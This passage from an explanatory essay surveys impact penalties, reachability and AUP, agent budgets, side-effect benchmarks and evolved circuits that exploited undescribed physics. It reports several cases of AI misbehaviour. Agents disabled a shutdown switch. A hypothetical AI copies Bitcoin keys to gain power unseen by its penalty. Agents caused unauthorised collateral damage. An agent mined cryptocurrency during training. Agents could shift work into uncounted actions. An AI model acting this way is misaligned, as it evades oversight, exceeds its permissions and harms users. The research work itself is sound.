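Counting all the energy divides every figure by five but doesn't change the ranking of the cells. Changing the sensor reverses the ranking, so for this robot a mistake about the sensor would matter more than a mistake about the meter.

The energy account can still give badly misleading results. Suppose we leave out idle energy, so that staying put uses none and each move uses 2 joules. A robot in cell 3 that moves once in a thousand steps, left or right at random, gets about 6 bits per joule. If it moves once in a million steps, it gets about 11, and the ratio keeps rising as the robot moves less often, because even a "stay" carries a little information and uses no energy. Takahashi and Hayashi warn about such artefacts. They recommend counting total energy by default and reporting how much control an agent has at each level of energy use, instead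 of a single ratio. The total should include the energy needed to prepare any blank memory the agent receives, which Maxwell's demon seemed to avoid.

Takahashi and Hayashi also ask researchers to publish a list of their choices with every result, including what the energy figure covers, what counts as doing nothing, how finely the sensor distinguishes readings, and how far into the future the measure extends. They describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark, not universal. The list would let a reader see that two laboratories had ranked the same robot's positions differently because one used a pressure pad, though it wouldn't settle which sensor is right.

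### Budgets for agents

An agent with a budget has a reason to exploit whatever the budget leaves out. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of tool calls and written tokens, but counts a tool call only if it succeeds. An agent that makes 10 successful calls and 40 failed ones has therefore used 10 calls, although the service may have handled all 50. *R³-Bench* (2026) counts written tokens in one test and tool actions other than routine file operations in another. These rules are sensible for comparing models on a fixed test, but they would be riskier as training targets because an agent could learn to shift its work into uncounted actions.

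Most such systems also handle only one type of resource at a time. Each agent in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) manages a single type, whose definition stays fixed for the whole run. Telling a model its limit also isn't enough to enforce it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in their prompts.

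In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that agents need budgets that combine money, time, tokens and risk. His example is an agent that looks after a cloud service, detects a fault and rents more machines. The cost becomes visible only after it has exceeded the budget. A limit on tokens might not help, because an order for a hundred machines can be as short as an order for one. Foster wants systems that predict a cost and step in before the agent incurs it.

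Agents themselves are not yet good at such predictions. *BAGEN* (2026) asked five leading models, at each step of a task, to estimate how much more they would need to finish it. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stopping early would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs.

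## A bucket of water: impact penalties at three levels of description

A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in its way. The fastest route is to run straight through the pool, kicking the bucket into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, uses this example to ask whether the robot could undo the kick.

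He answers that it depends on what people care about. If they care only about the rough quantity of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If an industrial process needs that exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If someone has kept the water because a much-loved husband took his last bath in it, the exact molecules matter, and nobody can get them back. A record of the bucket could therefore include just the quantity of water, the quantity and the salts, or every molecule, each a finer level of description than the one before.

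The example is a test for impact measures. Designers often can't list everything an AI system should leave alone, so they might instead subtract a penalty from its reward for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the system's utility as

U = u − μR,

where u scores its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much the impact matters. To be useful, R has to rise when the system uses up or takes over something valuable, even if nobody thought to mention it.

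### Billions of variables

Anything an AI does, even if it stays inactive, affects where atoms will be in the future, so Armstrong and Levinstein need a way to ignore most changes. Their main proposal is to choose perhaps billions of varied variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be the list of values these variables take. All worlds with the same V belong to the same cell.

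Let X mean that the AI comes on, and ¬X that it never does. The penalty is

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|,

which is the largest change in the probability of any one cell. To give ¬X some chance of happening, the designers could send the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

The probabilities are the AI's own forecasts, so effects it can't foresee don't count. Suppose it serves apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a high impact, since many small events could have swung such a close election.

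Now suppose the robot is certain to kick the bucket and refill it from the pool, and nobody would have touched the bucket otherwise. If V includes only the quantity of water an hour later, R is 0. If V also includes the salt content, which goes from 3.2 to 3.6 grams per litre, all the probability moves from one cell to another and R is 1. But if V includes the salt content only rounded down to whole grams, both figures are 3 and R is 0.

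At the level of molecules, R is 1 if V records whether the bucket still holds its original water. If V instead records the position of every molecule, each arrangement has only a tiny probability with or without the kick, so R is close to 0, almost the same penalty as under the crudest description.

### A thousand cells for a thousand others

The formula can also give a very low penalty for very important changes. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 cells without the AI, and any of 1,000 different cells with it. The AI has ruled out every outcome that was possible without it, but each cell's probability has changed by only 1/1,000, so R is 0.001. If V recorded only who wins an election, and the AI raised one candidate's chance from 50 to 51 per cent, R would be 0.01, ten times as high.

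R is large when the AI makes one particular cell very likely, which a powerful optimiser might well do. But the AI can control a lot without making any one cell likely. For example, 40 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way, give about 10¹² cells. If the AI fixed 20 of the variables and left the other 20 to chance, R would be only about one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein see a huge number of cells as an advantage because the AI has to meet all the constraints at once, but with this formula it also makes most penalties tiny.

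They mention that "softer" versions of the formula could work too. One is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. This gives 1 for the move to a thousand new cells, almost 1 for the AI that fixed 20 variables, and still 0.01 for the election. I think this is clearly better, but no formula of this kind can detect a change that V doesn't include.

Suppose the AI copies the private keys to a million Bitcoin wallets and doesn't use them. It can now spend other people's money at any time, but the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange stay the same, so R is 0. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a varied enough list of variables would make it impossible to gain great power without disturbing something on it. That seems plausible when gaining power requires factories, but less so when it requires a password. They also concede that an AI with enough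 control could set every variable to any value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that much control.

Another of their proposals needs no list. It measures impact by how much data, sampled at random from all the data about some later time, an ideal reasoner would need to tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the AI had ever been on. The less data the reasoner needs, the greater the impact. The AI has to estimate what this reasoner would conclude, which is hard, and small traces that nobody cares about could still reveal that the AI had been on.

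Physics alone may not supply the right variables for an impact penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider describing the world in terms of large objects such as animals, mountains and planets, but reject the idea. In their example, an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The positions of planets last a long time and affect distant things. These properties made minerals a better summary than unit positions in StarCraft, but they don't make the positions of planets important to people.

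### Which states the robot can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an agent can no longer bring about. If the agent can get from state x to state y in N steps, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = γ^N,

where the discount γ is at most 1, and R(x; y) is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. (This R is not the penalty in the previous formula.) Let s be the actual state, s′ the baseline state and |S| the number of states. The penalty, called relative reachability, is

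d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum covers every state y. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains count as zero.

For the bucket, let γ be 1, so that only permanent losses count, and let the baseline be a bucket that nobody has touched:

| States in the description | Reachable without the kick | Reachable after the kick | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, empty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
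| Original water, refilled, empty | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Eight arrangements of the original water, refilled, empty | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes the robot could stir the original water into any of the eight arrangements. The kick and what the robot can do afterwards are the same in all three rows.

More detail can also lower the penalty. If the refilled water also has eight arrangements, there are 17 states and the kick rules out 8 of them, so the penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.47. As with POWER in the sales chatbot example, the result depends on which part of the description someone splits.

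Real water also has far more arrangements than these eight. The molecules in a real bucket keep colliding, so the robot couldn't bring back yesterday's arrangement even if it had left the bucket alone. With γ below 1, almost every exact arrangement then has a reachability close to 0 with or without the kick, and the penalty nearly disappears. Relative reachability therefore penalises the loss of the bath water only if the description has a state such as "original water", which the robot could have preserved.

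With discounting, the robot is penalized for changing the salts even though it can restore them. Let the states be "right salts", "pool water" and "empty", and suppose the robot needs 50 steps after the kick to get the salts right again. With γ = 0.99, the reachability of "right salts" falls from 1 to 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, and the penalty is 0.39/3, or about 0.13. With γ = 1, the penalty is 0 because the robot can restore the salts eventually.

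Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. If the weights add up to 1 and "original water" has a weight of 0.9, the penalty for the kick is 0.9. If "original water" has a weight of 0, the penalty is 0, as it was when the description had no such state.

They also explain why a penalty for losing empowerment would be less reliable. An agent's empowerment could stay the same if it destroyed one option and created another, for example by replacing a dish of sushi with a vase. A relative reachability penalty would still count the loss of the sushi.

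### Sushi, vases and the choice of baseline

The other choice in designing these penalties is the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. The starting state is a natural baseline for an impact penalty. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never return to a state in which the dish is intact, so the penalty applies even though the agent did nothing. Agents with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the sushi off the belt.

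The inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, solves that problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. The vase would break without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. With discounting, the agent collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt.

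The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once and has no reason to reverse it. Because some effects take time, the calculation has to project both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing from then on. Relative reachability with this baseline performed well in both worlds.

It also did well in a third, where the agent has to move a box out of its way. Pushing the box down traps it in a corner permanently, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. A simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is at its maximum after either push, so the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box. That penalty would also be the same for breaking one vase or a hundred.

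The penalty also depends on the baseline. Suppose a gardener is about to empty the bucket. If the baseline is inaction, the robot gets no penalty for kicking it, because the original water would have gone anyway. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot gets a penalty of 1/3 unless it stops the gardener. Inaction can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty.

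### What other goals could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the right one. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that an agent with that goal could collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

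penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty/scale. A higher λ makes it more cautious.

For the bucket, take three auxiliary goals, to have a full bucket, to have the right salts and to have the original molecules. Each could attain 1 if the robot did nothing. After the kick, the robot can still fill the bucket at no real cost, can restore the salts with some effort, and can't recover the molecules:

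| Auxiliary goal | Value without the kick | Value after the kick | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full bucket | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The right salts | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The original molecules | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scaled penalty is 1.2/3 = 0.4 with all three goals and 0.2/2 = 0.1 without the molecule goal. Multiplying by λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, gives 0.27 and 0.07. If the shortcut through the bucket earns an extra 0.2 in reward, the robot goes round the bucket with all three goals on the list and kicks it without the molecule goal. If the designer added 97 goals unrelated to water, each also worth 1, to the original three, the scaled penalty would fall to 0.012 and the robot would kick the bucket.

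Turner and colleagues mostly draw goals at random instead of choosing them. In the gridworld with the movable box, just five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from trapping the box. They take this as evidence that what helps one goal tends to help many others, including the one the designer failed to write down.

However, a random reward function assigns rewards to states, so it can't distinguish outcomes that the description treats as the same state. With uniform random rewards, a patient agent that can stay in the best of n reachable states can expect a reward of n/(n + 1), as in the calculations of POWER. After the kick, it can reach only two states, so it can expect 2/3. Under the same three descriptions, the scaled penalty is then 0, 0.11 and 0.27, compared with 0, 0.33 and 0.8 for relative reachability. The penalties are lower, but they still rise as the description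 divides the original water into more states.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP with relative reachability in five gridworlds:

| Penalty | Keeps the box movable | Doesn't bump into a person | Allows shutdown | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Doesn't block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
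| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The version of relative reachability in this table uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses. The AUP agents with those features failed the same tests, and Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five with their baseline and absolute differences. So these results support their choice of baseline and formula, but they don't show that goals work better than states.

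### Why AUP penalises gains

An impact penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage an agent from becoming more capable. Suppose a robot picks up a charged battery, and this raises the value of three auxiliary goals from 0.5 to 0.9 each. A penalty based on the average absolute change would be 0.4. Relative reachability counts only decreases, so its penalty is max(0.5 − 0.9, 0) = 0, and the robot could collect every battery in the building without penalty as long as it didn't put anything out of its own reach.

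Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to give the agent a reason not to prevent its own shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off and it does nothing, it will achieve nothing. If it disables the switch, it can pursue almost any auxiliary goal. This is a gain compared with inaction, so a penalty that counts only losses gives the agent no reason to leave the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all differences did not.

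The comparison has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing in the first, it can still disable the switch in the second, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty is only 1. Comparing the agent with one that stays passive and gets shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of γ = 0.996. They deal with this by comparing what happens several steps later if the agent does nothing more.

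Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages an agent from making useful changes. A robot that charges its battery or builds a better tool increases its ability to achieve many goals, and the penalty doesn't depend on what the robot would use the energy or the tool for.

This penalty also applies only to the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel review an argument that an agent could avoid it by building a second agent to gather the resources. The first agent's abilities, and so its penalty, would stay the same, even though a powerful machine would now share its goal. A penalty for losses is harder to avoid this way, since a helper doesn't make up for an ability that the first agent has to keep. Whether a penalty covers the second agent depends on where someone draws the first agent's boundary, as with the stick that might belong to a person's body or surroundings.

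*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a related objection, that AUP and a variant of relative reachability protect the agent's own options but not other people's. Suppose a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key. The robot can open the door at any time, so with γ = 1 no state has become unreachable and relative reachability gives a penalty of 0, even though the person inside has lost nearly every option.

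### Is world state the wrong thing to measure?

Turner thinks the argument about molecules misses the point. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues that an event is a big deal to people when it changes their ability to get what they want, not when it changes a large part of the world.

He asks readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then with all their usual knowledge. He predicts that it would feel equally important both times. Conversely, if something scrambled a group of stars that nobody could ever reach, the world would change enormously but nobody would be worse off. He also describes people who learn that everything consists of particles and conclude that love can't exist. For a while they lose their sense of what matters and of what is a big deal. They regain it once they accept that valuable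 things can have parts, although they still believe in particles.

These are good arguments about what people mean by "impact". But Turner adds in a note that a person's view of the world must be able to represent what that person cares about, which rules out a view with only one state. A description of the bath water as only "full" or "empty" also fails this condition, because it can't represent the bereaved spouse's goal. That goal then can't be an auxiliary goal, and AUP gives the kick a penalty of 0. Turner's theory is compatible with many descriptions, but not all, and one has to know what people value to say which ones it excludes.

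Kaj Sotala, commenting on TurnTrout's post, uses money to show how values can produce a description. A pile of money might lie fifty steps in front of someone, behind them, or to either side. They can buy the same things in each case, so it makes sense to group these situations as "money within reach". Moving the money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri would change its position by trillions of kilometres but have no effect on what its owner can buy, so both places belong to "money out of reach". Sotala suggests that people form many of their concepts this way, by grouping situations according to what they can get from them.

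John Wentworth raises a harder problem in the same discussion. What people want depends on the variables in their picture of the world, and some of these may not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, may want the ghosts to be happy. An AI could use deception to preserve how happy the person could expect the ghosts to be, and it isn't clear what preserving the ghosts' actual happiness would mean. Turner agrees that the theory isn't ready to serve as an AI's objective. He sees AUP as a more modest tool, meant to stop an AI from drastically reducing people's power to get what they want, even if the AI does nothing to increase that power.

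### Some human preferences, but not all

Armstrong replies that a penalty can't treat the bucket correctly without some information about human preferences. In some situations the robot must not kick the bucket, in some it may, and in some it should, for instance if the water doesn't matter and the robot is in a hurry to do something important. The physical facts about the robot, bucket and pool could be identical in all of them. Always going round the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because almost every action causes a large and permanent loss for some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such losses could do almost nothing.

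But he doesn't think the robot needs a complete account of human values. People who disagree about a lot can still agree that refilling a bucket is a small matter and blowing up a factory isn't.

Others in the debate suggest that replacement cost could be an easy way to get this information. Spilling a salt mixture that is expensive to make sets back every goal that needs it, and a mixture with many uses is needed for many goals. AUP could then give a higher penalty for spilling an expensive mixture without knowing who wants it. This works well for the industrial water but badly for the bath water, which is useless for nearly every goal but one.

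Another suggestion is to look at later consequences. Suppose the salt water cools a nuclear reactor that will explode if the balance is slightly wrong. At the time of the kick, the change in the bucket is still small, but the explosion will show up in almost any reasonable description of the following day. A robot that could predict grief might detect the loss of the bath water in the same way, but it would still have to know that grief was worth including in the description.

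Commenting on Turner's post, riceissa objected that an AI that understood human values well enough to measure impact might not need an impact measure. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, answered that mistakes about values may do less harm in a penalty than in a goal. An optimiser pursues a slightly wrong goal as far as it can, possibly with disastrous results, whereas a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals might still protect most of what matters. This answer is convincing if the errors are small and scattered, but in the bucket example, leaving out a single goal can reduce the penalty from 0.4 to 0.1.

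Ricardo Meneghin thinks the agent's own model of the world may be enough to measure impact. A useful agent ignores the air molecules it pushes aside, because they don't affect its plans, but it has to keep track of people if they might help or hinder it. Large changes in this model could therefore measure impact without extra work. However, the agent keeps track of what matters to its own plans, so its model would include people who could stop the robot and probably leave out the history of their bath water.

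Armstrong's position seems right to me for ordinary losses, such as his bucket example. Very large losses, such as an AI taking over most of the world's energy, affect so many goals and show up in so many descriptions that the designer may not need to know much about anyone's values to recognize them. Turner mainly has these very large losses in mind.

### Side effects of software agents

Most of this work used gridworlds, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to such simple environments, partly because an agent must be able to observe the state of its surroundings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but estimates losses from imagined situations. It counts only negative changes, so an agent could gather resources without a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*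 (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents by replacing the values of auxiliary goals with scores from a group of evaluators.

The problem matters to developers in practice because agents can now send emails, edit files and change databases. OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects as one way to reduce the impact of its models' errors. Recent tests mostly define side effects by a list that someone writes for each task.

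*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as any change an agent makes that the user has not authorised. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a set of authorised changes. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included such damage. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails have that subject. By this standard, kicking the bucket is damage if the robot had no permission to move it, whatever the water was for. This avoids the argument about molecules, but it treats a harmless kick and a terrible one alike.

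*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate test for each harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent does this by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. Across 150 coding tasks, the agents completed 95 per cent on average, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which an earlier agent had already succeeded and caused the harm, so the gap is not a typical failure rate. On the other hand, their tests would miss any other damage, just as a list of variables misses the copied Bitcoin keys.

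Penalties can reduce such harm, though they usually make agents less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, sometimes harming an absent team. An explicit penalty for harming that team reduced the harmful share of favours in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also granted fewer requests for favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5.

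### Undoing a change in a database

Several recent systems apply Armstrong's original question, whether anyone could undo an action, to software. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those it can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for with some loss, and those it can't compensate for at all. It argues that removing these losses requires better tools, such as ones with a built-in way to cancel, rather than a better model. The kick fits any of the three categories, depending on whether the record of the bucket includes the quantity of water, the salts or the molecules.

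*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns such categories into a score between 0 and 1. An expert writes down in advance which tools reverse which others and how much each reversal loses. A plan to undo an action gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks any action that scores below 0.8. If the expert lists refilling as an exact reversal of spilling, with full confidence, the kick scores 1. If the expert lists it as compensation with a loss of 0.3, because of the salts, the kick scores 0.7 and the system blocks it. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer-service task, blocking raised the average reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped weaker models with airline bookings and often made stronger models do worse, though reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

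Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, are the most explicit about levels of description. They count a restoration as exact only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By their definition, a full record of a database covers its tables and rows but not the layout of the file on the disk. For Git, a system that tracks versions of code, it covers the files and any unfinished merge but not the timestamps in Git's index.

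A small difference can remain within those limits. In one experiment, an agent created a table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, which left an empty internal table that the database uses to keep count. Waghmare and Sufi use this case to distinguish exact restoration from acceptable compensation. Most users would never notice the leftover table, just as most people wouldn't notice the pool's salts in a refilled bucket.

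People also disagree about where the limits should be. One of the two researchers, with suggestions from an AI system, rated 148 tools on a five-point scale of reversibility, and only 75 of the ratings matched those already in their register. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

Their experiments also reproduce the problem with the starting-state baseline. An agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and someone then undoes the agent's action by deleting the table. The database is back in its starting state, but the colleague's work is gone.

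## Evolved circuits that used what their designers had not described

The empty table left behind in Waghmare and Sufi's database was below their level of description and made no practical difference to users. But in two experiments with electronic circuits, details that the designers had left out of their description decided whether a circuit worked. Both experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a population of designs, tests each one, and copies high-scoring designs more often than low-scoring ones. The designers chose the available parts and a way to score the output. They tested every design on a physical device instead of in a simulation, so anything that affected the device could affect the score.

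### Two tones and no clock

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Its output was meant to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the programmable chip he used, a grid of 64 × 64 logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Evolution could configure only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified a whole circuit.

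This would be easy with a clock to time the input, or with a resistor and a capacitor outside the chip to filter it, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the faster tone repeats every 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

To score a circuit, Thompson played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If i is the total for one burst, then

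score = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts)|.

The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit copying its input to its output would score zero, because evolution otherwise got stuck on such circuits.

An earlier version of the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, and those experiments failed. Suppose this threshold is 2.5 volts, and a mutation raises the average output for one tone from 1 volt to 1.2. The coarse score doesn't change, so selection can't favour the mutation, whereas the finer score rises slightly.

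Each generation had 50 circuits, and each test took about five seconds. Over 5,000 generations, that comes to

50 × 5,000 × 5 = 1,250,000 seconds,

or about two weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 generations the output was correct for both tones, with no visible errors.

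### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tested which parts of the circuit mattered. A program picked cells at random, froze their outputs at a constant value, and left them frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used the value it computed. Freezing others had smaller effects, such as an occasional false pulse. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests indicated that they slightly altered the delays of nearby signals. The main timing mechanism is still not fully understood, but it may depend on stray capacitance, the slight ability of wires and transistors to store charge. Neither a digital simulation nor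 a copy built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

A logic diagram is a coarse-graining of a chip, because it records each voltage only as 0 or 1. Engineers follow rules that make this description reliable, such as using a clock to give voltages time to settle before the next step. Thompson deliberately dropped these rules, and two devices with the same logic diagram could then behave differently. So the diagram is a good level of description for ordinary digital circuits partly because engineers build them to fit it.

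### A light bulb and an open window

During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes rose to 5 volts.

In Thompson's measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and outside that range it made errors only part of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms, exaggerates by saying that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature.

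The circuit also depended on the particular silicon it ran on. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of tests, performance was perfect again. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

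### A radio instead of an oscillator

In the second experiment, Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the results. The available parts were ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. An oscillator usually keeps time with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but Layzell provided no capacitors.

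The score used 20 measurements over 2 milliseconds. If a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant, then

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady output. If f was 60 Hz or less, the score was just a, so that a circuit got no credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was noise, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so evolution needed something else to improve on.

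Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the extremely high resistance of an open switch made the circuits sensitive enough to pick up the signals. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate also responded when someone brought a hand close to them.

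To see how a radio could get a high score, suppose the signal varies between 24 and 25 kHz during the 2 milliseconds, with an average of 24.5. The frequency part of the score is then

k × (24/25) × 24.5 ≈ 23.5k,

compared with a maximum of 25k. If Layzell had spread the measurements over a second, they might have ranged from 10 to 40 kHz. Even with an average of exactly 25, the frequency part would then be only 6.25k. The score could not distinguish an oscillator from a radio partly because it covered such a short time.

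### Limits on parts and limits on physics

Layzell banned capacitors as parts, but every switch on the board has a little capacitance. The parts list also had no aerial or outside source of timing, but the board and the PCs supplied both. The score depended on the output signal, not its source, and selection compared whole physical devices in a particular room. Electromagnetic coupling therefore became an unlisted resource, because it let the same ten transistors earn a score they could not have earned in a shielded room. An optimiser that raises a firm's recorded balance by altering the bank's database exploits a similar gap between the description and the physical system, as does an AI that copies Bitcoin keys without changing any variable in its impact penalty.

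An undescribed resource is not always a sign of a bad objective. Thompson's circuit did what he wanted by means that nobody had described, and he saw this as an advantage because it probably used less silicon than a human designer would have needed. The radio didn't do what Layzell wanted. A longer test could have revealed that failure, but Thompson's circuit would still have received a perfect score.

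Relying on undescribed details can also make a circuit fragile. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because they had been using it as a path to 0 volts. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but one oscillator failed if the computer set the circuit's switches in a different order.

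Someone had to choose the corridor robot's sensor before anyone could calculate its empowerment, but nobody chose a radio sensor for Layzell's circuits. Bird and Layzell argue that circuits could hardly evolve a sensor nobody chose in a simulation, where a programmer has to specify in advance which outside influences can affect a circuit. Their only earlier example is a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which threads of iron grew between electrodes in a chemical solution. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the device learned to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

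### Selection without a plan

The evolutionary algorithm changed designs at random and favoured those that scored well. Neither it nor the circuits had any model of radio waves or of resources, and it did not look for signals to use, store them up or keep options open for later. These experiments are therefore not evidence for instrumental convergence, which is about agents with goals. They do show that a system can use a resource without having any description of it, so an optimiser can exploit resources that its designers did not list.

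Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, include the evolved radio among 26 stories of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They conclude that a system that can achieve its goal by going outside its intended boundaries will do so. Layzell's results don't support such a strong claim, because half of his runs produced real oscillators in the same laboratory. This kind of search also doesn't always find a solution. *Evolution in Materio* describes both successful and failed attempts to evolve a tone discriminator in a physical material instead of a chip.

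Which solution a search finds probably depends on how hard each one is to reach. In another of the stories that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well. Leaving the area was much easier to learn than coordinating the units.

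Unlike evolved circuits, language-model agents can represent a resource and plan to use it. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that one such agent used computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency during training, although mining was neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

### Ten chips instead of one

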